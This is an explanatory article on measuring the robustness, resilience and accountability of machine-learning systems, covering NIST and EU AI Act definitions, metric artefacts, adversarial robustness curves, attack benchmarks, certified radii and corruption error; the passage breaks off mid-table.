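# Measuring the resilience and accountability of machine-learning systems

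## What resilience and accountability mean, and how a score can mislead

Machine-learning systems are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data, rather than from rules written by a programmer, as in older software. Banks use them to flag suspicious payments, employers use them to sort job applications, and software companies now let them carry out long tasks with little supervision. All of them fail sometimes, so researchers, standards bodies and suppliers have produced many metrics for how well a system keeps working when something goes wrong, how quickly it recovers, and whether anyone has to answer for what it does. The methods come from several older fields, including reliability engineering, statistics and computer security, so the vocabulary is mixed.

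A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. A fraud detector, for example, labels a card payment "fraud" or "legitimate". Most classifiers also produce a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how likely the answer is to be right. A classifier's accuracy is the share of cases it gets right on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers that were not used in training. An agent is a language model that acts through tools over several steps. It might search a database, read the result, choose a next step and then send an email or change a file.

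The model is only part of what can go wrong with an agent, and often with a plain classifier too. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and the technician accepts it, which leads to a wrong action on the machine even though no single component seems to have broken. "System" therefore means the model together with the data sources, software and people around it.

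### Robustness, reliability and resilience

A machine-learning system is robust if it maintains its performance when inputs or conditions change. It is reliable if it performs its intended function under stated conditions throughout a stated period. It is resilient if it withstands a disruption, or degrades gracefully where it cannot fully do so, and recovers afterwards.

Suppose a bank tests three fraud detectors. The first still catches the same frauds when merchant names are misspelt and timestamps are slightly off, so it is robust, at least to that kind of noise. The second always gives the same answer to the same payment, so it is consistent, which is a large part of being reliable. The third stops working when a data feed breaks, but engineers have it running again within an hour, which shows the recovery part of resilience.

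A detector can have one of these properties without the others. The noise-proof detector may crash every Friday. The consistent detector may miss the same type of fraud every day, in which case its consistency doesn't help the bank. A detector that has a single one-hour outage in a 30-day month runs for 719 hours out of 720, or 99.86% of the time. That looks excellent, but on a strict reading of reliability the detector failed. Its recovery time is one hour however payments are handled during the outage, but the handling matters a great deal. If every payment goes through unchecked until the engineers finish, thieves can exploit the outage. If the bank's software falls back on a crude rule, such as holding all payments above 1,000 euros, the system has degraded gracefully.

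Official definitions are similar but not identical. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out its own in a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The relevant part, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), takes two of them from an international standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022. The standard defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure" over a given interval and under given conditions, and robustness as the ability to perform about equally well "under a variety of circumstances".

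NIST defines resilience in two ways. In the first, AI systems are resilient if they can withstand unexpected adverse events and changes, or if they keep their functions and structure through such changes and degrade "safely and gracefully" where they must. A paragraph later, resilience is "the ability to return to normal function" after an unexpected adverse event. A tester using the first definition would probably measure how far performance drops during a disruption, while one using the second would time the return to normal. A detector that permanently loses five percentage points of accuracy could do well on the first test and fail the second, though both tests are consistent with NIST's wording. The framework does not settle which test to use, since it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. NIST is also revising the framework, so the wording may change.

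### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Its Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in systems the Act classes as "high-risk". Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. According to the Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach "an appropriate level" of all three and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

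It does not define robustness, and neither does the rest of the Act, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The closest the Act comes to a definition is a recital, reprinted on ai-act-law.eu as *Recital 75 Resilience of high-risk AI systems*, which explains technical robustness as resilience to harmful behaviour that stems from errors, faults, inconsistencies or unexpected situations. The Act therefore explains robustness in terms of resilience, whereas NIST tries to distinguish the two.

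Nolte and colleagues find that, under the Act, robustness concerns unintended causes and cybersecurity concerns deliberate ones. This distinction is awkward for a tester. If a faulty card terminal garbles an amount, the resulting mistake is a robustness problem, but if a thief garbles it the same way, the mistake is a cybersecurity problem, even though the detector receives identical numbers. NIST draws the boundary elsewhere and includes adversarial use under resilience. The same experiment can therefore appear under three headings, depending on which document the tester uses.

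Article 15 requires providers to declare the level of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but it names no metric and sets no minimum. It includes no equivalent duty to declare robustness. The Commission must "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it does not have to prescribe them. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* recommends the standard ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022 for its broad overview of metrics for classifiers, though providers must still choose among them. Nolte and colleagues add that the Act leaves unclear what part accuracy plays in measuring robustness. This matters because many of the robustness metrics in the research literature are accuracy figures computed on altered data.

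None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The regulation's reasons for the delay include the late arrival of technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates do not depend on the standards being ready. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of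 systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Article 15 would not normally apply to the bank's fraud detector. A Bank of Finland presentation quotes the credit-scoring entry in the high-risk list, which exempts systems that detect financial fraud. In a note on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, a law firm interprets the Commission's draft guidelines the same way, provided that fraud detection is the system's main purpose. A model that decides who gets a loan is not exempt, even if the same engineers built it from similar data.

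### Accountability

An actor is accountable when it must explain its conduct to a body that can judge that conduct and impose consequences. A model on its own cannot be accountable, because accountability requires at least two parties, one of which can bear a penalty.

When a fraud detector wrongly blocks a traveller's card, the bank may owe the customer and a regulator an explanation, and it may have to pay. The detector can provide a log of what it computed. A metric that describes a model, such as how complete its logs are, therefore measures a precondition of accountability, but not whether anybody reads the logs or acts on them. NIST similarly says that accountability "presupposes transparency", but it says little about who must answer to whom, a question political scientists have written about separately.

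Pan and colleagues argue that an agent should not be treated as a moral subject or as "the accountable control itself", though it is more tempting to hold software responsible when it chooses its own steps. They recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while giving it no more authority than an untrusted computer account. They also recommend that a separate mechanism enforce limits the agent cannot waive.

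### Constructs, metrics and artefacts

Robustness and accountability are constructs, that is, properties that somebody would like to measure. A metric is a rule that turns observations of a system into a number. "Hours from crash to restart" is a metric, and resilience is the construct behind it. Construct validity is the degree to which a metric captures its construct and nothing else. (Whether a construct exists at all apart from the tests for it is an old quarrel, and one can get some way without settling it.)

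A score depends on the set-up as well as the system. The set-up is everything the tester chooses: the test data, the thresholds, the wording of prompts, the number of runs, the judge who marks the answers, and the time window. Some set-up is unavoidable, but it can make scores misleading. A difference in scores is an artefact if it comes from the set-up and the tester reports it as a difference between systems.

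Artefacts of this kind are a practical concern when evaluating agents. Pan and colleagues warn that agent rankings, and the deployment decisions based on them, vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the running time, the judge and how the tester holds out data. One agent may look better than another only because the benchmark's tasks suit it. In a made-up example, agent X completes 80% of coding tasks and 50% of web tasks, while agent Y completes 60% of both. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, X wins by 65% to 60%. On a benchmark with one coding task for every four web tasks, Y wins by 60% to 56%. Someone with a known workload can use either result if the benchmark's mix matches that workload, but neither result shows which agent is better in general.

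Scores based on data from real use can also mislead. Pan and colleagues analyzed road tests by four developers of self-driving cars in California. They found that ranking the companies by the number of times their cars dropped out of autonomous mode gave a different order from ranking them by the number of times per mile. They conclude that a reported incident rate depends on a specific, versioned way of measuring and should not be treated as a property of the model alone.

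### Five checks on a metric

Five checks help to tell whether a metric reflects the system or the tester.

1. The set-up check: change something that the tester chose, such as the data, a threshold or the judge, and compute the ranking again. If the order of the systems reverses under an equally reasonable choice, the ranking does not belong to the systems alone.
2. The trivial-system check: compute the score of a plainly useless system, such as one with constant output. If it comes out on top, a good score is no evidence of the construct.
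3. The planted-answer check: build a case whose right result the tester already knows, for instance by breaking one component on purpose, and see whether the metric recovers it. A metric that misses a fault the tester put there deserves little trust on faults of unknown origin.
4. The accuracy check: compare the metric with plain accuracy across many systems. If both put the systems in nearly the same order, the metric has added little.
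5. The field check: compare scores from the laboratory with what the same systems do later in real use. The metric is worth having if systems with better scores go on to fail less often, or less badly.

The checks differ a lot in the time and data they need. The trivial-system check usually takes a few minutes and no new data, whereas the field check needs records of failures and of how much people used the system, which few organisations publish. The checks also differ in how strongly a bad result counts against a metric. The accuracy check is the most ambiguous. According to Pan and colleagues, average accuracy measures what a system is capable of and cannot by itself support a claim about reliability, so a reliability metric that merely follows accuracy does not serve its purpose. But a close match could also mean that more accurate systems really are more dependable, and the check cannot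 show which explanation is right. The planted-fault check is also limited, because engineers tend to plant faults that are clean and easy to describe, so a metric may find those and still miss the messy ones.

### One toy metric, two of the checks

For example, two fraud detectors might check ten card payments, of 20, 60, 150, 420, 440, 460, 570, 880, 1,400 and 2,000 euros, of which the three largest are frauds. One detector flags every payment above 500 euros, and the other every payment above 900. The 500-euro detector raises one false alarm, on the payment of 570, and the 900-euro detector misses one fraud, the payment of 880. Both are right on nine payments out of ten.

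Now define a robustness metric and call it steadiness. The tester picks an amount *d* and counts the payments for which the detector's answer stays the same however the amount moves, up or down, by as much as *d* euros. For a detector with a single limit *L* and *n* payments of amounts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, this comes to

steadiness(*d*) = (number of payments with |*x*ᵢ − *L*| > *d*) / *n*

because an answer can change only when the payment lies within *d* euros of the limit. Two useless detectors join the comparison, one that never flags anything and one that flags everything.

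| Detector | Accuracy | Steadiness, *d* = 10 | *d* = 25 | *d* = 50 | *d* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags above 500 euros | 9/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 9/10 | 6/10 |
| Flags above 900 euros | 9/10 | 10/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| Never flags | 7/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Always flags | 3/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |

The metric does badly on the set-up check. The 500-euro detector is steadier with changes of up to 25 euros and clearly less steady with changes of up to 100 euros, and the two detectors tie at 10 and 50 euros. Each result is true for its value of *d*, but the artefact appears when a supplier picks the convenient column and labels it "more robust". A good reason for choosing *d* would help. If amounts go wrong only through rounding between currencies, a few euros is the right range, but if thieves can choose the amounts they steal, a few euros is far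 too small.

The score depends on the test data as much as on *d*. Suppose the supplier of the 900-euro detector raises its limit to 1,100 euros. The detector still gives the same answers on all ten payments, but its steadiness at *d* = 100 rises from 9/10 to 10/10, only because the test set has no payments between 1,000 and 1,200 euros. Adding a payment of 1,050 euros would lower the score again.

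Steadiness does worse on the trivial-system check. Both useless detectors have perfect steadiness at every value of *d* because their answers don't depend on the amount. Showing accuracy in the next column should keep a bank from buying them, but this safeguard is weaker once suppliers start to tune for steadiness. A limit of 1,700 euros also scores 10/10 at *d* = 100 but misses one more fraud than before, and a buyer who looks mainly at the robustness column would count the change as an improvement.

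An obvious fix is to count a payment only when the detector's answer is both steady and right. At *d* = 100, the 900-euro detector then scores 9/10 and the 500-euro detector 6/10. The detector that never flags falls to 7/10, because it is right only about the seven legitimate payments. It no longer has the highest score, but it still scores higher than the 500-euro detector, which catches all three frauds.

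Counting frauds and legitimate payments separately avoids this problem. At *d* = 100, the 500-euro detector is steadily right on all three frauds and three of the seven legitimate payments. The 900-euro detector is steadily right on two frauds and all seven legitimate payments, and the silent detector on no frauds and all seven legitimate payments. The silent detector can be ruled out, since the 900-euro detector does better on frauds and equally well on legitimate payments. The other two can't be ranked until the bank decides how many false alarms it would accept to stop one more fraud.

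## Accuracy under worst-case input changes

The toy steadiness metric became more useful once it counted a payment only if the detector's answer was correct and did not change under any shift of up to *d* euros. Researchers who test image classifiers use the same rule to measure robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under every change up to a chosen size, called the perturbation budget ε.

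An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that the classifier gets wrong even though the correct answer hasn't changed. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Robust accuracy counts an input as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every allowed change, so a single harmful change among billions of harmless ones is enough to fail it. Robust accuracy can therefore be far lower than accuracy on blurred or foggy pictures.

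The tester also has to decide how to measure the size of a change. A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The ℓ∞ norm measures a change by the largest shift in any one of these numbers. The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. Limits on the ℓ∞ norm are usually multiples of 1/255, because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255.

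### The robustness curve

Each test input has a smallest change that leads to a wrong answer. Call its size *d*ᵢ, and set it to zero if the classifier is wrong from the start. With *n* inputs, robust accuracy is

ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with *d*ᵢ > ε) / *n*

Robust accuracy equals plain accuracy at ε = 0 and can only fall or stay level as ε grows. A published robust accuracy is the value at a single ε, whereas *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed plotting the whole function. The paper plots one minus robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs with an error somewhere within ε. This curve is the cumulative distribution of *d*ᵢ, the distance from each input to its nearest error.

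They also define a margin curve, which counts inputs whose answer changes, whether or not the original answer was right. This is the same as the unrepaired steadiness metric, and a classifier with constant output gets a perfect margin curve. Such a classifier does less well on the robustness curve. CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common in its test set, so a classifier that always answers "frog" has a robust accuracy of only 10%, though it keeps that 10% at every budget.

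### Why one budget is not enough

For years, most researchers reported accuracy at very few perturbation budgets, which are limits on how much an input may be changed. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single budget, five for a handful, and only five covered the range extensively.

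The next comparison covered five small networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with standard training and four with training meant to make them robust. Adversarial training, for instance, feeds the network attacked pictures along with their correct labels. The "maximum margin" methods push the boundary between classes away from the training pictures. The table gives the share of test pictures that each network misclassified under attack, so lower is better.

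| Training method | Error at ε = 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Robust loss | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Maximum margin with adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Maximum margin for several norms at once | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Among the four robust methods, adversarial training is best at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range researchers normally use for these pictures, so they could have tested a new method at any of the three without seeming unusual. The drop to last place depends on a gap of one percentage point, which a slightly better attack might close. The drop from first to third is much larger. Adversarial training leads the robust loss by five percentage points at 1/255 and trails it by eleven at 4/255.

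At a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network classifies 8% of the pictures correctly, less than the 10% that a trivial system gets by always answering "frog". When a model's robust accuracy is near or below that of a constant answer, the budget is too large for that model, and comparisons at that budget mean little.

Risse and colleagues also prove that there is no limit to how many times the lead can change between two classifiers as the budget grows. For any two separate lists of budgets, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier wins at every budget on the first list and loses at every budget on the second. In a small example with four inputs, the first classifier has distances 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5, and the second has 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 4.5. At ε = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first has 4, 2, 2 and 0 surviving inputs and the second has 3, 3, 1 and 1, so the lead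 changes at each step.

A fixed budget also gives developers a target. For two of the datasets that Risse and colleagues examined, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the curve bends near ε = 0.1, the budget that the developers had used in training. Training may have moved the class boundaries just beyond the distance the test would check. The supplier who raised a fraud limit from 900 to 1,100 euros gained steadiness in a similar way. A single score at ε = 0.1 would have hidden the bend, although the bend doesn't prove overfitting.

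### A weak test makes a model look strong

Drawing the true curve requires the exact distance *d*ᵢ for every input, which nobody can compute in reasonable time for a large network. Testers instead run attacks, which are programs that search for a small harmful change. A successful attack proves that *d*ᵢ is no larger than the change it found, but a failed attack may have missed a harmful change. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

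Suppose a change of 2/255 is enough to make a model label a picture of a cat "dog", but the attack finds no change smaller than 5/255 that does so. If the test allows changes of up to 4/255, the tester will wrongly record the picture as safe. If the attack often misses smaller changes like this, the test will overstate the model's worst-case accuracy.

Testing an attack on a case with a known answer can catch the crudest failures. For a linear classifier, which splits its inputs with a straight boundary, the distance from an input to the boundary has an exact formula. Göpfert and colleagues give it for several norms; in ℓ2 it is |*w*·*x* + *b*| divided by the length of *w*, where *x* is the input and *w* and *b* define the boundary. A tester can run the attack on such a classifier and check whether it finds the known distance. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because large networks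 have crooked boundaries that are harder to search.

The usual remedy is to run several attacks and keep the best result for each picture. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is a fixed sequence of four attacks with no settings to tune. RobustBench, a public ranking that followed in 2021, applies it to many models at set budgets in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Together they became the standard and removed one source of artefacts, because developers no longer chose the attack used to grade their own model. However, the budget stayed fixed, and AutoAttack does not show how close its result is to the true minimum.

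AttackBench, a benchmark for the attacks themselves, supplies a partial answer. It takes a pool of attacks and keeps, for each input, the smallest harmful change that any of them finds. The curve through those distances is the attack frontier. Each attack then gets an Attack Optimality Index between 0 and 1 according to how near its own curve comes to the frontier:

index = (*a*·*m* − area under the attack's curve) / (*a*·*m* − area under the frontier)

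Here *a* is the model's plain accuracy, *m* is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and both areas run from zero to *m*. If one attack finds distances of 1, 3, 2 and 4 on four inputs and another finds 2, 1, 2 and 3, the frontier is 1, 1, 2 and 3. Cut off at *m* = 3, the areas are 2.25 for the first attack, 2 for the second and 1.75 for the frontier, so the attacks have indices of 0.6 and 0.8. Used together they score 1. A score of 1 means only that nothing else in the pool did better, and a new attack could still lower the frontier.

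In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used this index to build ensembles of attacks under a fixed budget of queries (passes through the model). They tested 30 published defences, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, using 1,000 pictures for each model and norm. On 13 models not used to build the ensembles, the largest ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack in 28 of 39 comparisons at the standard budgets.

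The worst overestimate among those 13 was for an ImageNet model in the ℓ2 norm. AutoAttack left it with a robust accuracy of 20.3%, and the ensemble reduced that to 16.8% with 4,000 queries and 15.5% with 12,000. In the ℓ∞ norm, which most developers train against, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. So its ℓ∞ scores seem close to the lowest that current attacks can reach, while some of its ℓ2 scores are several points too high. The ensembles' attacks all follow the slope of the model's output, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks cannot fairly evaluate a defence that hides the slope or has none.

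Extra attack queries can only lower a model's accuracy curve, which allows a suggested shortcut for buyers. If a candidate's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, the buyer can reject the candidate without running the remaining queries. This saves money, but both curves are only upper bounds, so a new attack might still lower the established model's curve more than the rejected model's.

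### Certified radii

A certificate approaches the true value from below. Instead of failing to find a harmful change, the tester proves that none exists within a certain distance of an input. Randomized smoothing is a common way to get such a proof. The system adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent answer. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share *p* of all possible noisy copies (more than half) gets the winning answer, then no change with an ℓ2 size below

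*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the vote. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal distribution has a share *p* of its values. For σ = 0.25, a vote of 90% certifies a radius of 0.32 and a vote of 99% a radius of 0.58. When the runner-up's share *q* is known to be smaller than 1 − *p*, the sharper version is *R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*)).

Among all classifiers that give the winning answer to a share *p* of the noisy copies, the easiest to overturn has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the picture a distance *r* towards that boundary reduces the winning share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ), which stays above one half as long as *r* is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*). Any other classifier with the same *p* withstands changes at least as large.

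Certified accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the smoothed system gets right with a radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on that system's robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound. Stronger attacks can lower the upper bound, and more sampling can raise the lower bound, because a tester can only estimate *p* from a sample and must use a cautious lower estimate. If all of 1,000 noisy copies agree, the tester can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.9931, which certifies a radius of 0.62 at σ = 0.25. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the radius for the same model rises to 0.95.

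A certificate covers only the smoothed system, not the network inside it. It holds for the ℓ2 norm when the noise is normally distributed, and every answer takes many passes through the network. A larger σ allows larger radii but obscures more of the image. Because smoothing gives a radius for each input, it encourages developers to report full curves. Three of the five papers that Risse and colleagues counted as thorough were analyses of this method.

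### Replacing the budget with an area

In 2026, Scionis and colleagues confirmed on newer models that the choice of budget matters. They ranked the defences with AutoAttack at ten budgets. In the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places, and in the ℓ∞ norm all ten ImageNet models moved at least two. Some of this movement is unsurprising, because tiny budgets rank the models nearly by plain accuracy.

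The proposed Defense Optimality Index scores a model without using a budget. The defence frontier is the curve through the largest distance that any of the models achieves for each input, and it represents an imaginary model that combines the strengths of them all. A model's index is the area under its own robustness curve divided by the area under the defence frontier.

The area has a simple meaning. An input with distance *d*ᵢ adds 1/*n* to the height of the curve from ε = 0 up to ε = *d*ᵢ and nothing afterwards, so it contributes *d*ᵢ/*n* to the area. Adding up all inputs gives

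∫ ρ(ε) dε = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

which is the mean minimum distance. The index is thus a model's mean distance as a fraction of the frontier's. All models in one comparison share the same denominator, so ranking them by the index is the same as ranking them by mean distance. A new model can change everybody's score by raising the frontier, but it can't change the order of the models already there.

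A mean distance can hide large differences between inputs. If one model's four inputs have distances of 2, 2, 2 and 2, and another's have 1, 1, 4 and 4, the second model has the higher mean (2.5 versus 2), even though two of its inputs have smaller distances than any of the first model's.

| Distances | Mean | Index | ρ(1.5) | ρ(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 100% | 0% |
| 1, 1, 4, 4 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 50% | 50% |

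The uneven model does better on the index and at ε = 3. At ε = 1.5, though, the even model makes no errors and the uneven one fails half the time. The even model is therefore the better choice for a buyer who expects only changes of up to 1.5, despite its worse result on the index. Using the index still involves a choice about budgets, because it gives every budget the same weight up to the point where the frontier reaches zero.

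This affects which real model ranks first. Under the strongest attack ensemble, the ImageNet model with the highest robust accuracy at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 scores 54.1%, 0.1 percentage points ahead of the next, but it ranks fourth on the index. The index ranking holds steady when the attacks get more queries, and in six of eight combinations of norm and dataset it was identical at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. This is good evidence that the attacks were strong enough, but it doesn't show whether equal weights are right.

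Large budgets are the main worry, because a large enough change alters what the picture shows. Risse and colleagues found that the closest pair of CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes has an ℓ∞ distance of 0.27. Accuracy and robustness must come into conflict at half that distance, because the picture midway between the two lies within 0.135 of both and cannot belong to both classes. Risse and colleagues instead place the conflict at around the full 0.27. The usual budget of 8/255, about 0.03, is well below either figure. For a set of German traffic signs, the closest pair is only 0.07 apart, so the limit is 0.035 and the usual budget nearly reaches it. These limits are generous, because a picture can become unrecognisable long before it turns into another picture from the collection.

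The formula for the area does not impose such a limit, so the constant classifier can score higher than a trained network. No ℓ∞ change can exceed 1, or 255/255. Over that whole range, always answering "frog" gives an area of 10% × 255/255, or 25.5/255. The adversarially trained network in the table of errors above has a smaller area even under the most favourable assumptions. If its accuracy stayed at 100% up to 1/255, at 62% up to 4/255, at 32% up to 8/255 and at 8% from there to the end, its area would be 23.9/255. Scionis and colleagues have no constant classifier among their 30 defences, and adding one would break the index, because the frontier would never reach zero.

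Weighting changes by how likely they are would help. If the bank thinks that all changes between 0 and 1.5 are equally likely and larger ones don't occur, it can average the curve over that range alone. The even model then scores 100% and the uneven one 83%. The bank still has to choose the weights, but it can defend its choice with what it knows about its own payments.

### The choice of norm

Changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.03 and an ℓ2 size of 1.74. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both, so the single change is much larger in ℓ∞ but smaller in ℓ2. The gap is wider than in ℓ2 under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes (96 against 1), and wider again under the ℓ0 norm, which counts the changed numbers (3,072 against 1).

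Göpfert and colleagues prove that switching among the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms only stretches or squeezes a linear classifier's error curve, so the choice of norm does little harm when assessing one such classifier. With curved decision boundaries, the shape of the error curve can change. In one of their examples, all points lie at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola, so the ℓ2 curve jumps from no errors to all errors at one budget, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves climb in steps. Comparisons between models are even more sensitive to the norm. Risse and colleagues show that even two linear classifiers can have curves that cross in ℓ2 but never meet in ℓ∞.

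The table shows how much the rankings of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences depend on the norm. For each of the four norms, it lists the model that came first on the Defense Optimality Index and gives that model's rank under all four.

| Winner under | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| ℓ1 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| ℓ0 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 1 |

Each winning model had been trained against the norm in which it won, so a ranking in one norm partly reflects which test the developers had prepared for. On ImageNet, where all ten models were trained against ℓ∞, the rankings agree much better, and the same three models are near the top under every norm.

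No norm exactly matches what people notice. A small shift may be visible in a clear sky but not in foliage, yet it has the same size in both places under every norm. Göpfert and colleagues accept the norms as a rough substitute, on the grounds that people usually can't see changes that are very small under any of them. That argument works for pictures, but the bank would have to decide how many euros are equivalent to an hour's difference in the time of a payment, and it can't work that out by eyesight or mathematics.

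### Laboratory scores and real attacks

All these scores come from attacks that researchers run on their own computers, so a higher score may not mean that a model suffers less from actual attackers. Meyers (2025) states in the abstract of *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Umeå University in Sweden, that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of "real-world adversarial performance", and refers to the first of the thesis's six papers.

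In laboratory experiments, Meyers and two co-authors trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, applied a range of defences with many different settings, and attacked each version on 100 pictures with a small computing budget. Some defences helped against some attacks, but none helped against all, so a good score against one attack may not carry over to another. With 100 pictures, though, a robust accuracy of 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, so small differences between defences are mostly noise.

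The set-up check exposes a flaw in the paper's own alternative. Meyers divides the number of wrong answers by the computing time and compares the result with safety standards that set limits in failures per second. A model that makes ten errors on 100 pictures in one second has a rate of ten per second. On a computer twice as fast, it makes the same ten errors in half a second, so its rate doubles to twenty. Pausing after every answer would lower the rate without preventing any mistakes.

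The claim about real-world performance may still be true, but only a field check could establish it, and these experiments don't include one.

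## Accuracy under natural changes in the data

Many of the problems a deployed model faces arise without an attacker. Camera lenses fog over, a hospital switches to a different stain for its tissue slides, and a bank's customers start paying by phone. Such changes cause distribution shifts, which are differences between the data a model was built on and the data it receives later. Testers usually measure average accuracy on the shifted data instead of searching for the worst change to each input. A shift can also make a model's confidence misleading or force engineers to retrain it, but the metrics in this section measure only the share of correct answers.

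A model that does well on ordinary data tends to do well on shifted data too. Researchers measuring robustness therefore try to remove the part of a model's performance on shifted data that its accuracy on ordinary data explains, by comparing the model with others. The result depends a good deal on the comparison they choose.

### Corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the test photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and damaged them in 15 ways, among them noise, blur, fog, altered brightness and JPEG compression. Each kind of damage comes in five severities. If *E*(*f*, *c*, *s*) is the share of photographs that model *f* gets wrong under corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

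CE(*f*, *c*) = Σₛ *E*(*f*, *c*, *s*) / Σₛ *E*(AlexNet, *c*, *s*)

where both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, usually written as a percentage. Lower is better. AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, is the reference model, so its own mCE is 100. The later network ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80 for Gaussian noise, a kind of random grain. AlexNet gets 88.6% of the grainy photographs wrong, so ResNet-50 gets about 71% wrong.

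Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions hide more of the picture than others. They add that "any baseline will do", but the reference also determines how much each corruption counts. AlexNet gets only 56.5% of the brightness pictures wrong, so a percentage point of error there adds 1.6 times as much to the mCE as a point on grainy pictures. A different reference can reverse a ranking, as in this made-up case with two corruptions:

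| Model | Error, noise | Error, brightness | Plain average | Score with AlexNet as reference | Score with a reference that errs on 60% and 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 50% | 69 | 75 |
| B | 70% | 30% | 50% | 66 | 77 |

*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average error alongside the mCE, so readers can see whether normalizing by the reference model's errors changed the result. It also warns that studies have prepared the corrupted images in slightly different ways, so mCE values from separate papers may not be comparable.

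### The relative form and its flaw

A low mCE may only mean that a model is accurate. To isolate the damage done by corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts each model's error on clean pictures. With all the brackets in place, as *DFM-X* (2023) prints them, it is

Relative CE(*f*, *c*) = Σₛ [*E*(*f*, *c*, *s*) − *E*clean(*f*)] / Σₛ [*E*(AlexNet, *c*, *s*) − *E*clean(AlexNet)]

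Suppose one model misclassifies 20% of clean pictures and 50% of corrupted ones, a gap of 30 points, while another misclassifies 40% and 60%, a gap of 20. The second model has the better relative score because its gap is smaller, even though it makes more errors on both kinds of picture.

Real networks show the same pattern. The last row adds a constant classifier, whose scores follow from AlexNet's published errors.

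| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
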